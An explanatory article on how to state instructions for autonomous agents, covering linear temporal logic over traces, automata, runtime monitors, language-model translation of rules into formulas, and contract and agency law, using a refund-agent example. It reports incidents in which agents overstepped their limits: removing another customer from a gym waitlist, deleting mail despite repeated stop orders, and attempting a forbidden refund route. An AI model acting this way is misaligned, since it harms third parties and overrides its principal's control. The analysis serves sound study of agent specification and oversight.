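# Specifying goals and instructions for autonomous agents whose future actions are still open

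## What an instruction fixes and what it leaves open

An autonomous agent is a system that receives a task and decides for itself which actions will carry it out. Warehouse robots and customer-service programs built on large language models can both be agents in this sense. People instruct such agents to bring something about, maintain it or avoid it. When an instruction is given, the agent has not yet acted on it, so nobody can point to the actions that will satisfy or violate it. Logicians and computer scientists have therefore worked on how to state an instruction precisely enough that anyone can later tell whether the agent obeyed it, and on how to judge an agent that has done only part of its work.

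### One act, or a result

"Press this key now" specifies one act and when to do it. The person giving the order has made every choice, and a second later any onlooker can tell whether the agent obeyed. If the instruction is "Deal with the refund requests", the agent has to find the requests, look up the orders, perhaps ask somebody, and then pay or refuse, but nobody has specified these acts, their order or their number.

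In *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, lecture notes on a textbook by Michael Wooldridge, Leuştean (2024) compares two ways to instruct an agent. An instructor can write a program that the agent will follow exactly, but the instructor then has to think through the whole task, and the agent cannot handle circumstances the program does not cover. Alternatively, the instructor can tell the agent what to do without telling it how. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang make a similar distinction between products. Code fixes the path in advance in what they call workflows, while the language model directs its own steps in agents. They recommend agents for open-ended problems, where a developer cannot write down a fixed path. They list issuing refunds among the actions a customer-support agent can take.

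An instruction may leave open means that its author would have ruled out. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells a case from the Australian broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew asked his assistant, Anthropic's Claude running through agent software called OpenClaw, whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. It moved him up by removing another customer from the list. When Andrew asked it to put that person back, it said it could not. The TechRadar editor who wrote the piece now adds a sentence to his prompts that forbids an agent to alter other people's bookings, or to do anything irreversible without asking him. That sentence is a standing instruction, meaning that it applies to everything the agent does afterwards and no single action completes it.

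### Trace, strategy, specification

Judging an agent requires a trace, the ordered record of its actions and the events it meets. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes each step of a language-model agent as a tuple (n, a, r, i), where n is the name of the tool the agent used, a is the arguments it passed, r is the result that came back, and i is the step's position in the sequence. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment. Whoever builds the system decides what counts as one step, and a deadline of "three steps" has no definite meaning until they do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), which calls the trace an execution path, points out that coarser steps make rules less precise.

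The part of a trace that has already happened is its prefix. A continuation is one way in which the prefix could go on, and there are usually many, because the agent is not the only one who acts. In Leuştean's model the environment starts in a state e₀, the agent performs an action α₀, and the environment answers with one of several possible states. The agent does not know beforehand which it will be. It sees the new state, acts again, and a run builds up:

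e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂ –α₂→ …

Leuştean defines an agent as a function from histories to actions. Such a rule, which picks the next action from the history so far, is a strategy. A strategy differs from a list of actions because the same strategy can produce different traces. For example, "If the supervisor has approved, pay; if she has refused, write to the customer; otherwise wait" produces different traces under different supervisors. Leuştean's agents are deterministic, so the same history always yields the same action. A language model may choose different actions given the same history, so its strategy gives each possible action a probability.

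A specification is an instruction stated precisely enough to classify each complete run as compliant or non-compliant. Leuştean writes it as a function Ψ that assigns each run 1 or 0. Two common kinds are achievement tasks, where the run must reach at least one of a set of goal states, and maintenance tasks, where it must never enter any of a set of bad states. Writing these conditions as temporal formulas is a separate skill.

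A specification of this kind can cover the whole run, so the outcome alone may not show whether the agent met it. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one, the agent searches, reads a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without opening anything. Grading only the answers would give both runs the same score, but only the first satisfies a rule that the agent must search before answering. A test that looks only for damage can also miss violations. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that treats the user as a principal who authorises an agent within a defined scope, starts from the observation that an agent can go well outside that scope without damaging anything.

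### The refund agent

A constructed example will serve from here on. A shop lets an agent handle refund requests and gives it three standing instructions.

- **A:** make no payment before approval.
- **B:** give every request a reply.
- **C:** give every request a reply within three steps.

One customer writes in, and the session leaves this trace:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
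| 1 | A request for a refund arrives | Customer |
| 2 | Order looked up | Agent |
| 3 | Approval of the refund | Supervisor |
| 4 | Payment | Agent |
| 5 | Reply to the customer | Agent |

After step 5 the session ends.

The agent has obeyed A, because the approval at step 3 precedes the payment at step 4. It has obeyed B, because the only request got a reply. It has broken C, because "within three steps" of a request at step 1 means by step 4, and the reply came at step 5. If the supervisor had approved only after the payment, the customer would have ended up with the same money and letter, but the agent would have broken A.

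The three instructions also leave a great deal open. None of them requires the agent to pay anyone, so an agent that immediately refused every request would satisfy all three, which the shop presumably did not intend.

Real rules for such agents look much like these. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the retail rules of τ-bench, a test suite for customer-service agents. One rule requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. Another allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a user who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there although its instructions contained the rule. A call that refunds money to PayPal looks the same whether or not the customer originally paid that way, so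 Kamath and colleagues record the state of the shop's data at each step of the trace, along with the calls and their outputs.

### Four questions at every step

Stop the refund agent at any step and there are four things one might want to know.

1. Has the agent complied so far?
2. Would some continuation comply?
3. Can the agent bring such a continuation about?
4. Will it?

In ordinary speech, people treat these questions as one ("is it doing what we told it?"). This does little harm for an instruction like "press this key now", because a moment later we can answer all of them by checking whether the key was pressed. For instructions that take longer to carry out, the questions can have different answers.

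At step 2, C's trace holds only the request and the lookup. The agent has until step 4 to reply, so it has complied so far. A continuation with a reply at step 4 would comply, and the agent can bring it about because it is free at that step to write to the customer before it pays. However, its strategy is to pay first, so it will not reply until step 5. The trace at step 2 doesn't show this failure because the failure lies in how the agent will choose later.

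Small changes to the story give other patterns. Suppose the shop's mail system holds back every reply until the supervisor has decided. If she decides at step 3, the agent can still reply at step 4, so a compliant continuation exists. But the agent cannot make her decide in time, so it cannot bring about that continuation on its own. Or suppose the lookup shows that the customer has closed the account and left no address. Then no continuation contains a reply, even though the deadline has not passed.

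| C at step 2 | Complied so far? | Some continuation complies? | Agent can bring one about? | Will it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent free to reply, but pays first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replies wait for the supervisor | Yes | Yes | No | Only if she decides in time and the agent then replies at once |
| No address for the customer | Yes | No | No | No |

In the middle row, an agent with a quick supervisor ends up complying even though it could not have guaranteed this at step 2. Whether that is good enough depends on what the instruction required. *Giving Instructions in Linear Temporal Logic* (Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that an instructed agent should act to ensure that a given formula comes true. An agent that complies only because its supervisor was quick has done little to ensure that.

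Logicians use stit logic, named after "sees to it that", to describe precisely what it is for an agent to bring something about. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains agency as the ability to restrict which histories remain possible. At each moment, the histories still open fall into separate groups, one for each choice the agent has. The agent picks a group, and what others do helps determine which history in that group becomes the real one. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the example of going to a concert, which excludes every future in which I stayed at home but does not fix the rest. Similarly, when the refund agent replies at step 4, it excludes every continuation in which the customer hears nothing but leaves open when the payment will follow. Over several steps, this becomes a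 game. In Leuştean's version, the agent plays against the environment and can fulfil a task if it has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

Whether the agent *will* comply is a matter of the strategy it actually has. Leuştean offers three definitions of success for a given agent in a given environment. The pessimistic one requires every possible run of that agent to satisfy the specification, and the optimistic one requires only that some run does. The probabilistic one adds up the probabilities of the runs that satisfy it:

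P(Ψ | Ag, Env) = Σ P(r | Ag, Env), over all runs r with Ψ(r) = 1.

The optimistic definition counts only runs that this agent, with this strategy, might produce, so it is narrower than asking whether some continuation would comply. If a refund agent always pays before it replies, none of its runs with payment at step 4 satisfies C, however many compliant continuations were open at step 2.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, encountered the gap between "can" and "will" when she used OpenClaw on her own inbox. She told the agent to suggest what she might archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", an instruction of the same form as A. The agent could always have waited, but it started clearing old mail. In the screenshots that Simon Willison describes on his weblog, it kept executing commands while she typed three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening.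 The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her explanation is that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and that the instruction was lost in the process. If so, the strategy was picking actions from a history that no longer contained the instruction. She was not certain of this explanation. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and had perhaps missed one.

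### Why there is often no plan to check

It is difficult to settle all this beforehand by asking the agent for its plan and letting it start only if the plan agrees with the instructions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models generate plans by a partly random process and that the plans may be open-ended. The paper defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ) and allows for checking it before, during or after execution.

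Many agents act without a complete plan. At step 1, the refund agent has not decided on a payment at step 4. It chooses each action after receiving the previous result, and it has not yet read the order record or received the supervisor's reply. Kaptein and colleagues add that the same agent may take different paths on the same task, so "there is no single behavior to verify". Even for the next step, a checker can inspect only the proposed action, because its result does not exist yet.

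The paper considers which of eight sample rules a company could check before a task begins. The company could check that nobody has altered the agent's definition since its registration, that its documentation is complete, and that it runs only at permitted hours, because these three rules depend on the agent and the clock. The other five depend on what happens during the run. One of them, which is close to A, says that a high-risk agent may take no external action before a human has approved. Whether the agent complies depends on whether an approval is already in the prefix when it proposes to act, and there is no prefix before the run starts. The paper reports no experiments, so this is an argument from how such agents work, though it is hard to see what an experiment would add.

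An agent could be said to have a strategy from the start, even before it has a plan, but one can check that strategy only if it is available in a form that can be inspected. In Leuştean's model the agent is a function, and if the function is small enough, one can go through every history it might meet. In a workflow, a developer can read the possible paths off the code. Nobody has a language model's strategy in a form that allows this. Kaptein and colleagues describe the set of possible behaviours as combinatorially large and, for agents that can write and run their own code, potentially unbounded.

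One can sometimes take an action away in advance. If the refund agent has no means of paying and no way of acquiring any, every continuation satisfies A, and nobody needs to see a plan. The shop would then have to pay refunds some other way.

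## Writing an instruction as a formula over time

The refund agent's three instructions are in English, and judging the trace by them required some unstated decisions, such as treating step 4 as the last step "within three steps" of step 1. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that requires the author of an instruction to state those decisions. A program can then judge any trace without interpreting English. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and researchers have since applied it to robots, learning agents and the tool calls of language models.

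### The operators

A formula starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. The refund agent needs four of them, *request*, *approve*, *pay* and *reply*, each true at the steps where that event happens. The usual connectives join them (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), and temporal operators relate one step to later ones. On a trace with a last step:

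- X φ ("next") holds at step i if there is a step i + 1 and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at step i if φ holds at i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds at step i if φ holds at i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") holds at step i if φ U ψ does, or if φ holds at i and at every later step.

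A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. The list of operators could be shorter, because some can be defined from others. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on teaching agents to follow LTL instructions, takes only "next" and "until" as basic and defines the other temporal operators from them: F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

Pnueli's LTL describes infinite traces, which suits a lift controller or an operating system that is never supposed to stop. For tasks that end, such as a refund session, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined LTLf in 2013, which has the same operators over finite traces. The definitions above are the finite ones. The same formula can mean something different on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, "keep checking the inbox", written G F check, means that the agent will always check again. On a finite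 trace, F check also has to hold at the last step, which has no later steps, so the formula holds exactly when the last step is a check. An agent that idled all day and checked only at its last step before shutting down would satisfy it.

"Next" also has a problem at the last step, where X φ is false whatever φ is. The author often wants the weaker condition "if there is a next step, φ holds at it", written N φ below.

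### The three instructions as formulas

**A:** ¬pay W approve

No payment happens before the step at which approval comes, and if approval never comes, no payment ever happens.

**B:** G(request → F reply)

Whenever a request arrives, a reply comes at that step or later.

**C:** G(request → N(reply ∨ N(reply ∨ N reply)))

Whenever a request arrives, one of the next three steps is a reply, unless the session ends first.

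The formulas give the same results as the English versions on the refund session (request, lookup, approval, payment, reply). A and B hold, and C fails because none of steps 2, 3 and 4 is a reply.

A needs the weak until because a plain until, ¬pay U approve, holds only if approval comes at some point. If the supervisor turns the request down and the agent writes to tell the customer, the agent has done what the shop wanted but has still violated the plain-until formula. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which describes a module that keeps household robots within stated limits, makes this mistake when it translates "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" with a plain until. Read strictly, that formula requires the robot to put B in C, so a robot that touches neither object violates it.

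Using N in C is also a choice. If the session ends one step after a request, with no reply, C as written above still holds. B fails on that trace, so the missing reply is still detected, and C is needed only for late replies.

### Violations that nothing can repair

A prefix is *bad* for an instruction if no continuation of it satisfies the instruction. An instruction is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a liveness property if no prefix is bad for it.

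A is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a payment with no earlier approval, and the prefix ending with that payment is bad because a later approval does not change the order of events. B is a liveness property because adding a reply to any prefix makes B true. However long a request has gone unanswered, B is violated only if the session ends without a reply. C adds a deadline to B, which makes it a safety property. Its bad prefixes are those in which three steps have passed after a request without a reply.

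Some formulas are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, ¬pay U approve is equivalent to (¬pay W approve) ∧ F approve, which combines a safety property with a liveness property. C also belongs to neither class if its author writes X in place of N. A session that ends right after a request would then violate C, but it would not be a bad prefix, because a prompt reply would have repaired the violation.

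The definitions cover every sequence of propositions, including those the shop could never produce. If a customer has closed the account and left no address, no reply will come, yet B is still a liveness property because the formula contains nothing about addresses. We need facts outside the formula to determine whether some continuation complies *in this shop*.

This distinction determines what one can learn by watching an agent work. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) prove that, for a safety property, a checker that follows the run live finds a violation if and only if a checker that replays the finished record does, assuming the environment has done what is required of it. For an instruction like B, the two checkers can differ, because an unanswered request raises no alarm while the session continues but counts as a failure once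 the session ends. What a monitor should report before then is a separate problem.

### From a formula to an automaton

Applying these definitions doesn't require rereading the whole trace at each step, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, moves to another or stays put at each step of the trace, and accepts the trace if the machine ends in a state marked as accepting.

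One way to construct the automaton is by progression, a rewriting procedure that Vaezipoor and colleagues use to keep track of what an agent still has to do. After each step, progression replaces the formula with whatever remains of it. For "until" the rule is

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ),

where σ is the set of propositions true at the current step. Either ψ has just come true and nothing remains, or φ holds now and the same formula remains for the rest of the trace. Weak until follows a rule of the same shape. Applied to A, a lookup leaves ¬pay W approve as it was. An approval turns it into *true*, and a payment before approval turns it into *false*. No other remainder is possible, so the automaton for A has three states, one per remainder. A state is accepting if the agent may stop there without violating anything, which for A means every state except *false*.

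B needs two states, since either the agent owes a reply or it doesn't. C needs five: nothing owed, a reply due within three steps, within two, within one, and broken. Run on the refund session, the three automata pass through these states:

| Step | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Awaiting approval | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| 1 | Request | Awaiting approval | Reply owed | Due within 3 |
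| 2 | Lookup | Awaiting approval | Reply owed | Due within 2 |
| 3 | Approval | Satisfied for good | Reply owed | Due within 1 |
| 4 | Payment | Satisfied for good | Reply owed | Broken |
| 5 | Reply | Satisfied for good | Nothing owed | Broken |

The automaton's current state records everything about the past that matters to the instruction. In the automaton for B, the state "reply owed" records a pending obligation, but not who asked or when. The number of states can grow quickly. If ten customers each have a separate three-step deadline, a single automaton would need 5¹⁰ states, nearly ten million, whereas ten separate automata can track the same deadlines with five states each. Xiao and colleagues likewise run one checker per rule.

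An automaton also needs a way to decide at each step whether *pay* is true. Xiao and colleagues define a vocabulary of deterministic tests that involve no language model. The tests check whether the agent has called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how many times the agent has called the tool so far. In the paper, only the agent's own actions count as steps in the trace. Counted this way, the refund session consists of lookup, payment and reply. The reply is the third action after the request, so the agent that broke C above would have met the deadline.

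A formula can also separate what the agent must do from what others must do. Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent. The agent violates the contract only on traces where the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. In the earlier version of the story where the mail system holds back every reply until the supervisor has decided, the shop could write C as the guarantee and "the supervisor decides within two steps of a request" as the assumption. If she takes a week, the assumption fails, so the agent's late reply is no longer a violation.

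### A goal as a target state

Before temporal formulas, the common way to tell a planning program what to do was to describe the situation it should end in. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) works like this. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, define a state as the set s of propositions true in it, and a goal as a set g of propositions. The target states are all those that contain g:

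S_g = {s ∈ S | g ⊆ s}

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to any target state. For the refund agent, g could be {approved, refunded, answered}.

Such a goal cannot express A, because the final state contains the same three propositions whether the supervisor approves before or after the payment. The modeler can make approval a precondition of the payment action, which makes the violation impossible in the model, or add a proposition such as *paid-unapproved* that stays true once it becomes true. Both workarounds require the modeler to foresee the rule, whereas a temporal formula includes the order of events in the instruction itself.

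Target states have simple counterparts in LTLf. An achievement goal is written F goal, and a maintenance goal is written G ¬bad. Vaezipoor and colleagues combine the two in a small grid world, where they write the instruction to visit red and then green while staying off blue as F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue. A is a maintenance goal that lapses when approval comes, and B sets a new achievement goal each time a customer writes.

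### One approval, many payments

The formula for A looks right and passes on the sample trace. Now let a second customer write in during the same session:

request 1, request 2, approval of refund 1, payment 1, payment 2

The formula ¬pay W approve holds on this trace. After the approval, its automaton is in the state "satisfied for good", so no later payment can violate it. One approval in the morning would therefore permit every refund for the rest of the day, which is surely not what the shop meant by "no payment before approval".

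One repair makes each payment use up an approval:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → N(¬pay W approve))

There is no payment until an approval, and after each payment there is no further payment until a new approval. The automaton still has three states, but a payment now sends it from "approved" back to "awaiting approval". On the trace above, payment 2 violates the formula.

This version has its own gap, since the agent could collect approval for refund 1 and then pay refund 2. The propositions have to carry the order they concern, so that the requirement becomes, for every order o:

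(¬payₒ W approveₒ) ∧ G(payₒ → N(¬payₒ W approveₒ))

If the same order is approved twice in a row, say for a refund in two instalments, the automaton still permits only one payment, because it has no state for two unused approvals. Permitting both payments would require a counter. B has a similar defect, because two requests followed by one reply satisfy G(request → F reply). The fix is again to index request and reply by customer.

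The rule language of Kamath and colleagues uses variables for the indexing. Its rule for the shop policy "identify the user first" requires that, before any call to fetch an order's details, the agent has successfully looked up the user who owns that order. Identifying one customer therefore does not allow the agent to fetch the details of another customer's orders. An approval rule written the same way would stop payment 2, but not a second payment on order 1, because a "before" rule requires only an earlier matching call, and the same call can satisfy it more than once.

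All these formulas give the same result on the original refund session, which had one customer, one approval and one payment. To tell them apart, somebody has to think of a trace on which they give different results. The English sentence also does not specify which formula the shop wanted.

### Language models as translators

Few shopkeepers will write formulas with operators such as "weak until", so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary sentences into formulas. The basic technique is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few sentences with their correct formulas, followed by the new sentence.

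Most systems also break the job into parts. In Lang2LTL, a system for instructing robots in English, a language model first picks out the phrases that refer to things. The system matches each phrase to a proposition the robot can recognise, replaces the phrases with placeholders, translates the simplified sentence into a formula and puts the propositions back. Yang and colleagues borrowed this scheme in 2023 for a module they call a safety chip. The module first turns "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into a sentence about A, B and C, so the translator only has to recognise a common pattern. It translates each constraint separately and joins the results with "and", so it needs no examples of long formulas and no additional training.

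Dantas and colleagues describe other ways to divide the work. NL2LTL matches a sentence to one of a fixed set of patterns, each with a ready-made formula. A later method splits a complicated requirement into a hierarchy of simpler ones. nl2spec, from 2023, lets the model prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement. Of these techniques, only nl2spec could establish what the shop meant by "before approval", because the sentence itself does not contain that information.

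A translator must also be able to report that a goal cannot be expressed. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that with an early version of their prompt, models often produced a formal goal even when the available propositions could not express what the tester had asked for. They reduced these errors by adding a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and telling the model to say when one applied.

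### How often the translation is right

A translation is syntactically correct if a parser accepts it, and semantically correct if it expresses the requirement its author had in mind. For example, the formula ¬approve W pay is well-formed and forbids approval before payment, so it is semantically correct only if that is what the author meant.

Dantas and colleagues centre their survey on the gap between the two, reporting that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct. Both figures come from the Planetarium benchmark of Zuo and colleagues (2024). The lower one is for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received a description and the rules of the domain but no worked examples. Of its outputs, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, meaning that a planner could find a plan for them. The upper figure is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after the researchers had trained it further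 on this task. The two figures therefore come from different models under different conditions and don't show the spread across language models in general.

Zuo and colleagues check whether a generated problem is correct by converting it and the reference problem into graphs of objects and facts. They add any facts that must be true in every reachable goal state, then test whether renaming the objects turns one graph into the other. This is a much better test than checking whether a planner finds a plan, since a planner can also find a plan for the wrong problem.

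I'd be careful about carrying the figures over to instructions like A, though.

The models had to write out all the objects and the starting situation as well as the goal. The goals were target states in three toy domains, with no requirements about order. Many of the errors came from models adding type declarations that the supplied domain did not have. Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored those declarations, so some of the failures came from habits in writing PDDL and had little to do with misreading the task.

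Results from 2026 vary widely with the test. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave 60 Planetarium problems to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and let it revise its output up to twice after automatic feedback. In the end, 26.7% of its outputs were semantically correct, or 41.7% with one worked example in the prompt. On a second benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the same procedure reached 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern. The automatic checks often accepted an output, while agreement with the reference varied more.

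Those automatic checks included a second language model that compared each output with the English description. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 13, which is close to chance. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to rely on one model to check another's translation.

Balyo and colleagues report much better figures. Six models from 2025 got between 92% and 96% of 90 goals right, and more than half of those goals came from employees of the researchers' company who had never written PDDL. Half of the 90 were impossible to express, and for those a refusal counted as correct whatever reason the model gave. Most of the errors were about whether a goal could be expressed, and mistranslations were rare. The models had to translate only the goal and were given the objects and vocabulary. This is closer to the shop's situation than Planetarium is, since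 the shop already knows which tools its agent has, but these goals, too, were target states.

For temporal formulas the evidence is more direct. *GinSign* (2025) separates the structure of a formula from the choice of propositions, and the difference is large:

 by the measurements in *GinSign*, Lang2LTL got the structure right in 100% of cases on three test sets, but once each proposition also had to match the right thing in the system, its score fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse. In the refund case this would be a correct "no … before …" attached to the wrong tool call.

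Checking a formula's form does not ensure that it matches the instruction's meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small models with retrieved examples and a grammar that rules out malformed formulas. This raised Mistral-7B's syntactic correctness from 10.0% to 92.8%, but its semantic correctness reached only about 40%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also tests whether a formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. Of its outputs, 86.2% passed every such test, but 27.8% had the correct meaning. That was the best result in the paper's comparison. With five examples each, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%, though both models are from 2024.

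The difficulty of translating an instruction into a formula depends more on the formula than on the sentence. In the benchmark of *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas grew longer, as their temporal operators nested more deeply and as their automata needed more states. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently. A is therefore likely to be hard to translate even though it is very short, because its careful version has nested operators and an index.

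Models translate simple patterns more accurately. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models given a few examples in the prompt translated most requirements perfectly or nearly so, including one the researchers had rated hard, provided that the trigger, response and time span were easy to separate. On one requirement, several models made the same mistake of writing an "if … then" the wrong way round. Reversing B in this way gives G(reply → F request), which an agent can satisfy by never replying to anybody.

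Kamath and colleagues also report that frontier models can translate rules from ordinary language into their rule language. This fits with the other results, because the rule language is built around a few forms such as "before" and "after", and a translator that only fills in a form has fewer operators to nest wrongly. However, the shop can state only the rules that these forms allow.

### Letting a person check the formula

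Because of these error rates, most of the careful systems have a person check the translation before the agent uses it. Yang and colleagues have an expert approve each formula before the robot must follow it. They rely on an earlier finding by Greenman and colleagues that checking an LTL formula is easier than writing one, even for experts. The shop would need to employ or borrow such an expert.

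Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, try to do without. Their system turns the formula into an automaton, translates the automaton's transitions back into English by a fixed scheme, and shows the result to the user, who can object in plain words and get a new formula. One of their examples shows what a user would have to notice. The instruction is to bring a toy to a whiteboard and watch out for a robot on the way, and the first formula is

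F(green_plush_toy ∧ F(whiteboard ∧ ¬robot)).

By the definitions above, this first formula requires the machine to be clear of the other robot only at the moment it reaches the whiteboard. Quartey and colleagues describe the formula as a loose rendering, and their planner treats the negated term as an area to avoid, so the machine may well stay clear of the other robot the whole way. A different planner using the same formula could send the machine straight through that area.

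Reading a formula back in English also has a weakness, because the translation can repeat the ambiguity of the original instruction. For example, ¬pay W approve becomes "no payment until approval", which is nearly the sentence the shop started with, so the shopkeeper would accept it. If she were instead shown a session with one approval and two payments and asked whether the agent did anything wrong, she would have to decide whether she meant that each payment needs its own approval.

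## Interpreting an instruction that does not cover the case

A shopkeeper who looks at a session with one approval and two payments can decide whether she meant to allow it. But she can do this only for sessions that somebody shows her, and the agent will produce others. In this one, a customer's cup has arrived broken:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for a refund arrives | Customer |
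| 2 | Reply, with the offer of a replacement cup | Agent |
| 3 | Acceptance of the offer | Customer |
| 4 | Replacement cup sent | Agent |
| 5 | Approval of the refund | Supervisor, who has seen only the request |

Instruction A allows the agent to pay now, because an approval has come. B and C require nothing more, because the customer got her reply at step 2. The agent therefore complies with its instructions whether or not it pays, but if it pays, the customer ends up with both a cup and her money. The shop never considered this situation, which exists only because the agent offered a cup at step 2.

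To cover every case in advance, someone writing an instruction would have to consider every history the agent might meet. If the agent chooses among ten actions at each step and the world can respond to each in five ways, six steps give 50⁶ histories, more than fifteen billion. A general rule covers most of them at once by ignoring nearly all their details, but sometimes one of those details matters.

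Writing the instruction as a formula doesn't help with this. A implies an answer about the cup, but there is no reason to think it is the shop's answer. The wording can also fail to cover a case. For example, neither the English sentence nor the formula settles whether an agent that sends a $30 cup without approval has made a payment.

### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down remote possibilities isn't worth the effort, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

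One example from AI safety research is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't mention vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, although the employment contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that any employer would want this, and that a court or a colleague would read the contract the same way.

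Courts fill such gaps in contracts partly with implied terms, which bind the parties even though nobody wrote them down. One example is the term that goods are fit for their ordinary use. Courts also look at the purpose of the agreement and the custom of the trade. If bakers in a town have always sold thirteen rolls as a dozen, a contract there for a dozen rolls may well mean thirteen.

Purpose and custom both suggest that a customer who gets a replacement cup should not also get a refund, and a new employee would probably work this out on the first day. The refund was meant to make up for a loss, which the replacement already does, and shops usually offer one or the other.

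Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need some counterpart to the laws and norms that fill the gaps in human contracts. Getting a machine to read those norms was a large part of the problem in 2018 but is a smaller part now. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, points out that language models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, without anyone translating them into code. But an assistant can know a norm and still not act on it. The assistant that moved its user up a gym waitlist by removing somebody else could presumably have explained why people don't do that.

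### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, buyers and employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The extent of this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

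The section also defines "reasonably". If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs, even if the words could mean something else. Otherwise, an interpretation is reasonable if it matches how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty.

An agent therefore can't rely on an instruction's wording when it knows the principal meant something narrower. An honest guess isn't enough either if no reasonable person would have made it. But if the agent made a reasonable judgement with the information it had, it keeps its authority for that act, even if the principal turns out to have wanted something else.

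Whether the refund agent could offer a cup at step 2 depends on facts about the shop. If its staff offer replacements every day, the offer is incidental to handling refund requests. If cups are sold out and the agent promises to buy one elsewhere at three times the price, it has probably exceeded its authority.

These rules apply to software only by analogy, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Some of the terms, such as "notice", are hard to apply to a language model. Summer Yue suspected that her inbox agent lost her instruction when the software shortened the conversation. A human assistant who forgets an order has still received it, but it's less clear what a language model has notice of once the text is gone from its input. For the user's sake, it seems better to count the instruction as received and treat the loss as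 a defect in the system.

### Law as a limit on instructions

A human agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and *Law-Following AI* proposes the same limit for AI agents. It calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to her instructions. A loyal agent may be law-following, meaning that it refuses to break the law on her behalf, or it may be an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever that serves her interests.

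A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time. The article compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he has a lot to lose if he is stopped. If the shop's owner orders the refund agent to refuse every refund, including those that consumer law guarantees, a henchman works out how many customers are likely to sue, while a law-following agent tells the owner that it can't refuse the guaranteed ones.

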